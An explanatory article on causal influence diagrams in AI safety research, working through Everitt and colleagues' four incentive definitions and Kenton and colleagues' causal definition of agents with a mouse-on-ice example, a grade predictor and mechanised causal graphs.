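# Causal definitions of agents and the concept of incentive in causal influence diagrams

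## What does a causal influence diagram show, and who decides what counts as the agent?

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent variables, and its arrows represent the effects of one variable on another. Each node is labelled as a decision, a utility (a quantity the decision-maker tries to maximize), or a chance variable (anything else). AI safety researchers draw these diagrams of machine learning systems, often before the systems are trained, to work out what a system would gain by knowing or influencing.

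People have traditionally used influence diagrams to help a decision-maker find a good strategy, and they still do. For example, the method in *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) searches a diagram for the strategy with the highest expected utility. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead read the diagram as a description of a system trained on an objective, and asked what it implies about the system's behaviour. In one of their examples, an algorithm picks posts for a user in order to collect clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the designers would like to know whether the best policy for getting clicks involves manipulating those opinions. This is a question about incentives, which Everitt and colleagues regard as properties of the decision problem.

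Asking these questions requires already knowing which part of the system is the agent. In 2022 Kenton, Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to identify the agent by experiment in *Discovering Agents*, which treats an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. It is not obvious how the two ideas fit together, since the first assumes that the agent has already been identified.

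### Structural causal models and interventions

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse has a probability p = 0.75 of ending up on the side it chose and 0.25 of slipping to the other side. Cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

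Three variables describe this example: the direction the mouse chooses (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). A structural causal model, a tool developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, gives each variable a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. The functions are deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the noise terms, which are independent of one another. X equals D when X's noise term is "grip", which happens three times in four, and the opposite of D when it is "slip". U equals 1 when X matches the side where U's noise term has put the cheese. An arrow runs from one variable to another whenever the second variable's function depends on the first, so the graph here is D → X → U.

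Because the noise is kept separate from the functions, one can hold it fixed, change something else, and work out what would have happened in the same trial. Suppose the mouse went right without slipping and found nothing, because this was one of the rare trials with the cheese on the left. If it had gone left under the same noise, it would not have slipped and would have eaten the cheese.

A hard intervention fixes a variable at a value. In the example, do(X = right), in Pearl's notation, means picking up the mouse and putting it down in the right square. Formally, this replaces the function for X with the constant "right" and leaves every other function unchanged. The mouse then gets the cheese with probability 0.9, whichever direction it had chosen.

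Fixing a variable's value is different from observing it. Suppose the mouse picks its direction by a fair coin flip. Someone who sees it in the right square should assign a probability of 0.75 to its having chosen to go right, while someone who put it there has learned nothing about its choice and should stay at 0.5.

A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes, usually without cutting it off from them. Sand on the ice might raise p from 0.75 to 0.95. The mouse's choice still affects where it ends up, only more reliably. Moving the cheese so that q drops from 0.9 to 0.1 is a soft intervention on U. (A hard intervention is the limiting case, where the new function ignores its inputs and always gives the same value.)

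### Decisions, utilities and what the agent sees

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph without cycles whose nodes someone has sorted into decision, utility and chance nodes. Everitt and colleagues call chance nodes "structure nodes" and require that nothing lies downstream of a utility node. By convention, decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds and chance variables are circles, so in the mouse's diagram D is a square, U is a diamond and X is a circle.

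Arrows into a decision are information links, which show what the agent knows when it acts. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, give a standard example with four nodes: a starting state, an action, a next state and a reward. A dashed arrow from the starting state to the action means the agent sees the state before it acts. Solid arrows run from the starting state and the action to the next state, and from the next state to the reward.

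If a variable has no arrow into the decision, the agent does not observe it, but the variable may still affect what the agent does observe. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. The model receives each applicant's gender and high school but not their race. In their example, race affects which high school a student attends, so it can still affect the prediction.

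Chance and utility nodes come with functions, as in a structural causal model. A decision node has no function until the agent supplies one. This function, called the policy, takes what the agent observes and returns an action, possibly with some randomness. When a diagram has several decisions, the function for a single decision is called a decision rule.

The mouse observes nothing before it moves, so its policy is just a probability of going right. If we add a chance node for the cheese's location and an information link from that node to D, the mouse can see where the cheese is before it moves. It then has four deterministic policies: always left, always right, towards the cheese, and away from the cheese. A mouse that follows the "towards the cheese" policy goes left on some days and right on others without changing its policy. The causal definition of agents depends on this distinction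 between changing an action and changing a policy.

An optimal policy is one that makes expected utility as large as possible. (With several utility nodes, one adds them up.) For the original mouse, which cannot see the cheese, the sums are short. If it goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its grip when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

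If it goes left, it needs to slip towards cheese on the right or keep its grip towards cheese on the left:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3

A mouse that goes right with probability r therefore has an expected utility of 0.3 + 0.4r. This is largest at r = 1, so the only optimal policy is to always go right.

In general, going right earns (2p − 1)(2q − 1) more than going left. With the original numbers, the difference is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the gap between 0.7 and 0.3. Right is better when p and q are on the same side of one half, and left is better when they are on opposite sides. So if somebody moves the cheese and q becomes 0.1, the payoffs swap and left becomes optimal. The same happens if the floor changes so that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose, say with p = 0.25. If both changes happen, right is optimal again. If either p or q is exactly one half, every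 policy earns 0.5, including the coin flip, so every policy is optimal. Such ties matter for incentives because an incentive has to hold under all optimal policies.

The diagram shows only the nodes, their labels and the arrows, not these numbers. Everitt and colleagues call the graph together with its functions and noise probabilities a structural causal influence model. Many such models share the mouse's graph, including one with a dry floor and one where the cheese never moves. They also analyse only diagrams with a single decision, which they consider adequate for supervised learning and for the one-off choice of a policy in a longer task. When there may be several agents, Kenton and colleagues use a game graph, in which colours show which decisions and utilities belong to which agent.

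### The labelling problem

Giving the mouse its optimal policy assigns the decision node a function, D = right. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, whose equations no longer show that D is a decision.

This is a problem because things other than the mouse can satisfy the same equations. If a clockwork toy that can only roll to the right replaces the mouse on the same ice, it ends up in the right-hand square in 75% of trials and reaches the cheese in 70% of trials. We could not distinguish the toy from the mouse by recording trials, however many we ran.

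Interfering with single trials doesn't distinguish the toy from the mouse either. An experimenter could turn either one round by hand, lift it into the left square, or swap the cheese over once it has set off, and the two would still produce matching results. Kenton and colleagues point out that, in general, a mouse that learns only from earlier trials can't adapt to a change made within one trial. The two would behave differently if the experimenter moved the cheese permanently and gave the mouse time to learn about it, and Kenton and colleagues base their definition on that experiment.

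Kenton and colleagues' own example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. An earlier paper, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), treats "device" and "agent" as two ways to describe the same system. A device description lists which outputs follow which inputs. Kenton and colleagues read the proposal as counting a system as an agent when an objective gives a compressed description of its behaviour, and they object that a single two-way choice is already too short to compress. "Always go right" is about as short as a description can be, so the proposal would not distinguish the mouse from the toy.

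Incentive analysis depends on how the modeller labelled the variables. Its graphical tests refer to "the decision" and "the utility", and for one kind of incentive the test is whether a path of arrows runs from the decision to a utility through the variable of interest. In the mouse's diagram such a path runs through X, so the diagram allows for an incentive to control where the mouse ends up, which seems right. If the toy's diagram is given the same labels, the same conclusion follows for the toy, even though it isn't trying to get anywhere. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the modeller marks the mouse's D as a chance node, the diagram has no agent whose incentives one could analyse.

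People draw safety conclusions from these tests. *MONA* (2025), which describes a training method meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking, applies the path test to diagrams in which the system's action is the decision node. It proves that, in these diagrams, a system trained this way has an incentive to control the state that follows directly from its action and the rewards tied to that state, but not later states. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all of these states and rewards. The proof carries over to a real system only if the diagram has the decision and the utilities in the right places.

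Kenton and colleagues complained in 2022 that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification. Recent work mostly still does this. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward, Everitt and colleagues, 2026) includes the decision and utility nodes in its set-up, and the utility is the training objective the developers chose. The paper defines an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies, but this definition requires a diagram that already contains the agent's decision node.

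Taking the decision and utility labels as given is reasonable in a simple training set-up, because developers know which output they are training and which objective they wrote down. It is less reasonable when nobody designed the diagram with much care. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model draws a diagram of its own task, assigns the decision and utility nodes itself, and consults the diagram while it works. A checking function looks for cycles, disconnected parts and other structural faults, but a structurally sound diagram with the utility label on the wrong node could still pass.

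Even with a perfect experiment for finding agents, the modeller would still have to choose the variables. In Kenton and colleagues' procedure, if the true utility is missing from the model, its parents are labelled as utilities instead. For example, if the mouse's diagram omits "gets the cheese", the mouse appears to value being in the right square for its own sake. Similarly, if the true decision is missing, its children are labelled as decisions. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency relative to a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. How widely to draw an agent's boundary is also an open question, and in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when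 a group of agents counts as a single one.

zac_kenton (2022) announced the causal definition in a forum post, also titled *Discovering Agents*. Ryan Carey, a coauthor of the 2021 paper on incentives, replied that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. To apply it to a physical system, one first has to say which part of the system is its policy, and Carey doubted that there is an objectively right answer, for example about whether a spinal reflex counts. Everitt agreed that the formalism relies on such a division of the variables, but he thought that repetition supplies a natural one. When the same situation recurs, one can distinguish what varies within a single round from the rules that hold across rounds. The modeller still has to say what the variables of a single round are.

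## What do Everitt and coauthors mean by an incentive?

Everitt and his coauthors use "incentive" to mean a relation between a decision problem and one of its variables that holds under every optimal policy. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, a reason to do something, such as a bonus or a fine. The mouse on the ice has an incentive to control where it ends up, because the only policy that gets it the most cheese does so by affecting its position.

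### How the terms changed

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) traces the vocabulary to two terms from 2019. An agent had an "observation incentive" for a variable if it could gain utility by seeing the variable before it decided. It had an "intervention incentive" if it could gain utility by choosing the variable's value. Decision analysts already knew both quantities as value of information and value of control.

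Carey and colleagues objected that these incentives covered things the agent couldn't do. A chess program always had an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even though it couldn't make the opponent resign. A pilot had an observation incentive for the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Neither fact helps predict what the program or the pilot will do.

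Their two replacements, the response incentive and the control incentive, require that the agent can respond to or influence a variable and also stands to gain from doing so. Their example is a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can neither influence it nor know about it in advance, so there is neither incentive on it. The lecturer knows the number of graduate students in the class and should take it into account, so there can be a response incentive on it. The lecturer also knows the reviews of their latest paper, but there is no response incentive on them because they make no difference to the test.

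In 2021 Everitt and colleagues brought all four ideas together and used the word "incentive" only for the 2020 pair. They gave the two notions from 2019 their old names back, value of information and value of control. These names fit better because the two notions measure what an agent would gain from an ability it may not have. They also renamed the control incentive the "instrumental control incentive", which makes it clearer that the agent influences the variable as a means of getting utility.

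### The four definitions

Let V(M) be the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve in a model M. A variable X that is not downstream of the decision D has **value of information** if

V(M with the link X → D) > V(M without that link).

We can add a chance node for the cheese's location to the mouse's diagram, with an arrow into U. A mouse that can't see the cheese does best by always going right, which gives an expected utility of 0.7. A mouse that can see the cheese should always go towards it, and reaches it with probability 0.75, the chance that it doesn't slip. Seeing the cheese is therefore worth 0.05. If the cheese were always on the right, seeing it would be worth nothing.

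**Value of control** compares the model with one in which X behaves differently. X has it if, for some soft intervention g on X,

V(M with g in place of X's own function) > V(M).

If the unsighted mouse could choose its square without slipping, it would always pick the right-hand one and earn 0.9, so control of its position is worth 0.2. Control of the cheese's location is worth 0.05, since the mouse could put the cheese permanently on the right but would still sometimes slip. As with the chess program and the resignation, the mouse would benefit from moving the cheese, but none of its choices can move it.

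The definition uses soft interventions because an agent may benefit from changing how a variable depends on its causes. In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who consults a weather forecast to decide whether to water his lawn. He would like the forecast to be more accurate, but fixing it permanently at "rain" would not help him.

Both comparisons let the agent adopt a new optimal policy in the changed model. A mouse that has always gone right gains nothing from seeing the cheese unless it starts to go left when the cheese is on the left. The other two concepts are defined by what happens under a fixed optimal policy.

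X has a **response incentive** if, for every optimal policy, there are a value x and a setting ε of all the noise terms such that

D(ε) under do(X = x) ≠ D(ε).

In other words, forcing X to take some value would change the action in at least one case. The sighted mouse has a response incentive on the cheese's location because its only optimal policy is to go towards the cheese. If an experimenter moves the cheese from right to left before the mouse looks, the mouse goes left under the same policy. Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress that these interventions come after the agent has settled its policy.

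The **instrumental control incentive** is harder to define because it concerns whether the influence an agent already has over a variable X matters for utility. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, which is a counterfactual inside another one, because giving the agent full control of X would only measure value of control again. Let X(d) be the value X would have taken if the decision had been d, under the same noise. The definition then evaluates utility with the original decision but with X set to X(d), so the change of decision affects utility only through X.

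There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

E(U under do(X = X(d)), given o) ≠ E(U, given o),

where o is what the agent observes and both expectations are under that policy. The 2020 version asks for at least one o with positive probability and one alternative decision d that make the two sides differ. The 2021 version attaches the incentive to a particular o and leaves d without a quantifier, but the sensible reading is again that one such d is enough.

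The original mouse observes nothing, so o is empty, and its optimal policy is to go right. The alternative d is "left". There are four combinations of noise:

| Noise | Probability | Square after choosing right | Utility | Square if it had chosen left | Utility with that square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grip, cheese on right | 0.675 | Right | 1 | Left | 0 |
| Grip, cheese on left | 0.075 | Right | 0 | Left | 1 |
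| Slip, cheese on right | 0.225 | Left | 0 | Right | 1 |
| Slip, cheese on left | 0.025 | Left | 1 | Right | 0 |

The actual expected utility is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7, and the counterfactual one is 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3. These differ, so the mouse has an instrumental control incentive on its position.

Here the nested counterfactual gives the same number as making the mouse go left, because the choice affects utility only through position. The two numbers would differ if the choice also affected utility in another way. Suppose running right is uphill, and the effort lowers the mouse's utility by 0.1. Going right now gives a utility of 0.6, and going left gives 0.3. In the nested counterfactual, the mouse is where it would have been had it chosen left, but it has still made the effort of running uphill, so its utility is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The effect of position alone is therefore 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

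Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe the same construction as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other has all the remaining effects. X has an instrumental control incentive if changing the copy that works through X makes a difference to utility. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who study intention, use a related hypothetical that leads to the same test on the graph.)

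### Finding incentives in the graph

Applying these definitions requires the model's functions and probabilities, which a designer often doesn't have. The 2021 paper's main results are graphical criteria that require only the graph's arrows. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that graph has it.

The criterion for value of information relies on d-separation, a standard way of telling from a graph whether learning one variable can give any information about another. Let Z be the set of variables whose values one already knows. Z blocks a path between two variables, whichever way its arrows point, if either of these is true:

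- The path contains a chain A → W → B or a fork A ← W → B, and W is in Z.
- The path contains a collider A → W ← B, and neither W nor anything downstream of W is in Z.

Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. If some path stays open, they are d-connected.

Chains and forks are fairly intuitive. Once you know which school a student went to, learning what influenced that choice gives you no more information about the teaching there. Colliders work the opposite way, because learning the common effect connects the two causes. Suppose a program guesses students' grades at random. You can't infer anything about a student's grade from the guess alone, but if you also learn that the guess was accurate, you know the grade.

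A graph admits value of information for X exactly when X is d-connected to a utility downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. An observation that fails this test is "nonrequisite", meaning that an optimal agent can ignore it. Mr Jones also knows whether his newspaper has arrived, but this observation is nonrequisite because it gives him no information about the grass that would help him decide.

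Deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation gives the minimal reduction of the graph. Two of the criteria refer to this smaller graph:

- A graph admits a response incentive on X when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to the decision.
- A graph admits value of control for X when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility.

Without the deletion, the newspaper would pass both tests, since arrows lead from the newspaper to the sprinkler and from the sprinkler to the grass.

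The graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, or to X itself if X is a utility. This criterion needs neither d-separation nor the minimal reduction. Directed paths are enough because influence travels only forwards along arrows, while information travels both ways. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain even though wetting the ground doesn't make it rain.

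### The grade predictor

The university's grade predictor, which takes an applicant's gender and high school as inputs, shows how a variable can meet one of these criteria and not another. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, race affects high school, high school affects the quality of education, and education affects the student's grade. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is accuracy, which depends on the prediction and the real grade. Gender's only arrow goes into the prediction.

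We first test whether gender is requisite by conditioning on the prediction and the high school. The route from gender through the prediction to accuracy is a chain, and conditioning on the prediction blocks it. Another route runs from gender to the prediction, back up to high school, and through education to the grade. The prediction is a collider on this route, so conditioning on it opens the route there, but high school is a fork that we also condition on, which blocks the route. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction removes its link to the prediction.

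High school passes the test, because nothing known to the predictor blocks the route through education and grade to accuracy. Its link stays, and so does the directed path from race through high school to the prediction. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, although the predictor never sees anyone's race. Applying all four criteria gives:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
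|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grade | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The last column has no entries because the prediction doesn't affect the student. Education and grade have value of information but no response incentive, because observing them would help the predictor but it can't observe them.

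To illustrate the response incentive on race, suppose there are two schools, North and South, and students get a high grade with probability 0.7 at North and 0.4 at South. The most accurate policy is to predict "high" for North and "low" for South. Each student has a noise term drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Group A students go to North if their noise term is below 0.8, and group B students go there if theirs is below 0.2. Three-quarters of the group A students at North would have gone to South if they had belonged to group B, and the policy would have predicted a low grade for them instead of a high one.

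This is what counterfactual fairness forbids. Under that standard, which Kusner and others proposed in 2017, a policy is fair with respect to an attribute A if

Pr(D = d under do(A = a′), given o and a) = Pr(D = d, given o and a)

for every decision d, every possible set of observations o, and every pair of attribute values a and a′. One uses what is known about a person to infer their noise terms, changes the attribute, and checks whether the distribution of decisions changes. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it.

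Kusner and others had already shown that a decision can be unfair only towards attributes upstream of it. Gender is upstream of the predicted grade, so a badly trained predictor could treat men and women differently. But that wouldn't make its predictions more accurate. Unfairness towards race is a more serious problem for the university, because in the example above better training makes it harder to avoid.

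Carey and colleagues report the criticism that counterfactual fairness condemns too many decisions, since one might think it acceptable for race to affect a decision through a relevant factor such as where someone lives. They suggest a combined test, which finds an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both a response incentive and what they then called an observation incentive. The grade predictor would pass, because race adds no useful information once the high school is known. This test seems too lenient, because the better a system's stand-in for race is, the less the system gains from knowing race itself, and a system with a perfect stand-in would always pass.

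### Side effects

An agent can also affect a variable without gaining anything from it. Suppose the mouse leaves footprints in the snow on whichever side it runs to. The optimal policy puts footprints on the right, but the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them because no arrow leads from the footprints to the cheese.

In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) adds the concept of impact incentives for this. They cover an agent's influence on a variable, whether that influence helps the agent get utility or is only a side effect. The footprints and the mouse's position would both count. Carey introduces the concept in a chapter that extends the 2021 paper under the title "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact".

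The addition matters for safety because an agent with no instrumental control incentive on a variable may still change it, and people can easily assume it won't. For example, if the designers of a content recommender stop rewarding it for the effects of changed opinions, it no longer has an incentive to change users' opinions, but the posts it picks may change them anyway.

### What follows about a real system

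The sentence "The grade predictor has an incentive to respond to race" could be about the graph, a particular model, or the software the university is running, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

The claim that a graph allows an incentive is the easiest to check, but also the weakest. The graphical criteria are sound, meaning that if a graph fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive. They are also complete, meaning that if a graph passes, at least one model with that graph has it. Carey and colleagues prove completeness for control incentives by building such a model. Each variable on the path from the decision to the utility copies the one before it, and every other variable is zero. Utility then equals the decision, so the agent must choose 1 to maximize it, but would get 0 if the variable being tested behaved as though the agent had chosen 0. A model like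 this may be very different from the system the designer is worried about.

Whether a particular model has an incentive depends on its probabilities as well as its graph. If the floor is so slippery that the mouse's choice makes no difference, the instrumental control incentive on its position disappears, although the graph still admits one. If South students got high grades with probability 0.55 instead of 0.4, the most accurate policy would be to predict "high" for everyone. The response incentive on race would then disappear, even though South would still be the worse school.

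Whether a real system acts on an incentive depends on how close its policy is to optimal. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour imperfectly, and only if the agent is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list other influences on behaviour, including computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm. For example, a half-trained predictor might ignore high school, or use gender for no good reason.

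An incentive must hold under all optimal policies, which makes it a property of the task. It can therefore be worked out before any system exists, and two systems that work differently inside have the same incentives if they face the same decision problem. If the definition required an incentive to hold under only some optimal policy, it would include habits that an agent could drop without doing worse, such as going left on Tuesdays when both directions are equally good.

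This requirement means that an agent can lack a response incentive on a variable when another variable can substitute for it. Suppose the mouse can both see and smell the cheese, and each sense is perfectly reliable. One optimal policy follows sight and ignores smell, and another does the reverse, so the mouse has no response incentive on either sense, though it does have one on the cheese's location. Carey and colleagues similarly warn that the lack of an incentive to control a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy, because an incentive to control the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

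Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphical criteria don't measure how strong an incentive is. A mouse that keeps its grip 51% of the time gains only 0.016 by going right instead of left, while the original mouse gains 0.4, yet both have an instrumental control incentive on position.

The analysis also assumes that the causal structure is known, which is hard to avoid. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. If the designer of the grade predictor left out an arrow from gender to education, the conclusion that gender is nonrequisite may be wrong.

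The definitions cover a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, by van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, extends one of the four criteria to diagrams with several decisions, provided that the agent remembers enough of what it knew earlier. Everitt, Fox and colleagues discuss two simpler approaches. A modeller can merge all of one agent's decisions into a single choice of policy, but then can't tell which decision an incentive belongs to. Or the modeller can fix the policies for all the other decisions and analyse the remaining one. This can give badly wrong results when other agents are involved. An adversary who knows that the agent has more information may play more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off. An analysis that keeps the adversary's policy fixed would not show this.

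## What makes a system an agent on the causal definition?

On the causal definition, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Kenton and colleagues trace this definition to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain some systems by what they believe and want. They take from him the idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it chooses an action because it expects the action to lead to something it wants.

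A firm, for example, sets the price of its product to maximize profit. If its customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm found out, it would probably charge a different price. A rock that blocks a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. So the firm is an agent and the rock isn't, even if the firm's price and the rock's size are both the best possible in present circumstances.

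The firm has to find out about its customers' new habits, because otherwise it would keep the old price. *Discovering Agents* puts words like "knew" in quotation marks, and its test requires only that information about the change can affect the policy. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its own definition of agency on this one, quotes a wording in which systems adapt "if they were aware" of the change. It describes the definition as functional rather than about conscious experience.

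### Mechanism variables

A mechanised causal graph adds nodes for things an ordinary causal graph leaves out, such as a policy or the slipperiness of the ice. Every ordinary (object-level) variable gets exactly one mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. In the mouse example, the mechanism of X, written X̃, is the probability p that the mouse keeps its grip, Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right, and D̃ is the mouse's policy.

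Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable and may also have arrows to other mechanisms. If the mouse changes its policy when the cheese is permanently moved, there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. The object-level part of the graph can't have cycles, but the mechanism part can, since two agents may each adapt to the other's policy.

People who build causal models usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, countries differ in altitude, but the physical law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same everywhere. An agent's policy breaks this assumption because it changes when other mechanisms do. Kenton and colleagues conclude that methods relying on the assumption are safe only for data that no agent helped to generate, which probably excludes sociological data and data from reinforcement learning agents in training.

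The arrow from X̃ to D̃ looks odd at first, since the mouse chooses a direction before it slips. Kenton and colleagues note the resemblance to a definition by Scott Garrabrant, on which agents are ways for the future to influence the past. Nothing really travels backwards in time, though, and they show how such an arrow arises with a bandit algorithm, a simple learning program that repeatedly chooses one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward:

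1. Draw two rounds, each with an arm, a reward and their mechanisms. The policy in round two depends on which arm the program chose in round one and what it received.
2. Remove the arm and reward of round one from the graph. The path from the first round's reward mechanism to the second round's policy, which used to go through the first reward, becomes a direct arrow.
3. Merge the two rounds' mechanisms. Observing the merged policy means observing it in round two, and intervening on it means setting it in both rounds.

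The resulting graph covers a single round and has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. The arrow summarizes what the program learned from the earlier round.

In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Carey objected that such an arrow can exist only if something in the real system represents the effects of the system's actions, and that it is unclear what qualifies. He asked how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be before it counts. The bandit derivation partly addresses this objection, because any record of past rounds that changes the policy is enough, even without a belief. But the derivation only works for situations that recur, and an ant may fight only one battle.

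### Which changes can the agent learn about?

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced the mechanised graph for games in which the players and their goals are already known. It distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which agents know about when they choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for agents to change their policies. One computes the effect of a pre-policy intervention by changing the game and then solving it, and reverses the order for a post-policy intervention.

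In one example, a worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and a firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker went to university but not which type they are. Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university, and the hiring system has no information about the intervention. This is a post-policy intervention, so the system keeps its old policy. The worker's expected utility is then −1.5 if that policy was to reject graduates, which can be optimal when nobody goes to university, and 3.5 if it was to hire them.

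Suppose instead that a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random, and the firm knows this when it sets up the hiring system. A degree now carries no information about whether someone works hard, and the hiring system's best policy is to offer everyone a job. The worker's expected utility is 4.25. Because this intervention is pre-policy, its effect includes the firm's reaction.

Hammond and colleagues point out that the distinction is about what agents know when they decide, whatever the order of play. (An intervention can also be known to some agents and hidden from others, a case that *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) adds to the framework.)

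In a mechanised graph, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism and a post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable. For the mouse, permanently moving the cheese is an intervention on Ũ, while moving it for one round after the mouse has finished learning is an intervention on U. Only the pre-policy intervention can reveal an agent. To measure its effect, the experimenter has to wait until the mouse has stopped learning and then watch enough rounds to estimate its policy. Kenton and colleagues note that, strictly, this would take infinitely many rounds.

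### Terminal edges

An arrow into D̃ shows that the mouse adapts to something, but not whether that thing is its goal. The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish the goal from the means by cutting a variable off from its effects. They do this by changing the mechanism of each of the variable's children in the graph so that the child no longer depends on its own causes. These changes have to be permanent so that an agent can learn about them.

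An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is a terminal edge if it passes two tests, which we can call the utility test and the decision test:

- **Utility test:** Ṽ still responds to W̃ after W has been cut off from its effects, for at least one way of cutting it off.
- **Decision test:** Ṽ stops responding to W̃ once V has been cut off from its effects, for every way of cutting it off.

If W passes the utility test, its value doesn't depend on anything it leads to. The decision test checks that V adapts because of what V can bring about. To see why this is necessary, suppose a rod connects the clockwork toy's steering to the cheese stand, so that moving the stand to the other side turns the toy around. The toy now "adapts its policy" to the cheese. U has no effects to cut off, so the arrow from Ũ to D̃ passes the utility test. Now suppose the toy also ends up in the right-hand square whichever way it is steered.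 Moving the stand still turns the steering, even though steering no longer affects where the toy goes, so the arrow fails the decision test.

The rigged toy arguably meets the one-sentence definition of an agent, since its policy changes when the consequences of its actions change. But the decision test rules it out, so the formal definition is narrower.

### Finding the graph by experiment

Kenton and colleagues' Algorithm 1 takes the results of interventions and produces a mechanised causal graph with the terminal edges marked. It has three steps:

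1. For each ordered pair of variables, W and V, hold all the other variables fixed and change W. If V's distribution changes for any choice of settings, draw an arrow from W to V.
2. Sort the arrows into those between object-level variables, those between mechanisms, and those from a mechanism to its own variable. If there is an arrow of any other kind, or an object-level variable that doesn't have exactly one mechanism, stop and report an error.
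3. Apply the utility test and the decision test to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the arrow as terminal if it passes both.

The mouse's graph has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to check for an arrow, and most are straightforward. Changing the mouse's direction changes where it ends up, so there is an arrow from D to X. If we hold its position fixed, changing its direction doesn't affect whether it gets the cheese, so there is no direct arrow from D to U. Changing the mouse's policy doesn't alter the ice or the cheese's usual location, so no arrows run from D̃ to the other mechanisms.

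The interesting pairs are those where D̃ might respond. The table below gives the mouse's expected utility for each direction under several permanent changes. The experimenter cuts position off from the cheese by giving the mouse the cheese half the time, wherever the mouse is, and cuts direction off from position by always putting the mouse in the right-hand square.

| Situation | Going right | Going left | Best policy |
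|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Sand on the ice (p = 0.95) | 0.86 | 0.14 | Right |
| Cheese moved (q = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Mouse usually slips (p = 0.25) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Position cut off from cheese, p = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Position cut off from cheese, p = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Direction cut off from position, q = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
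| Direction cut off from position, q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Tie |

Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 reverses the policy, so there is an arrow from Ũ to D̃. The arrow is terminal because it passes both the utility test and the decision test. It passes the utility test automatically, since nothing lies downstream of U. It passes the decision test because, when the mouse always ends up on the right, moving the cheese changes how often it eats but gives it no reason to choose differently.

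Lowering p to 0.25 also reverses the policy, so there is an arrow from X̃ to D̃. This arrow fails the utility test because the mouse values its position only as a way to get cheese. When the mouse gets the cheese half the time regardless of where it is, it no longer has a reason to respond to the ice.

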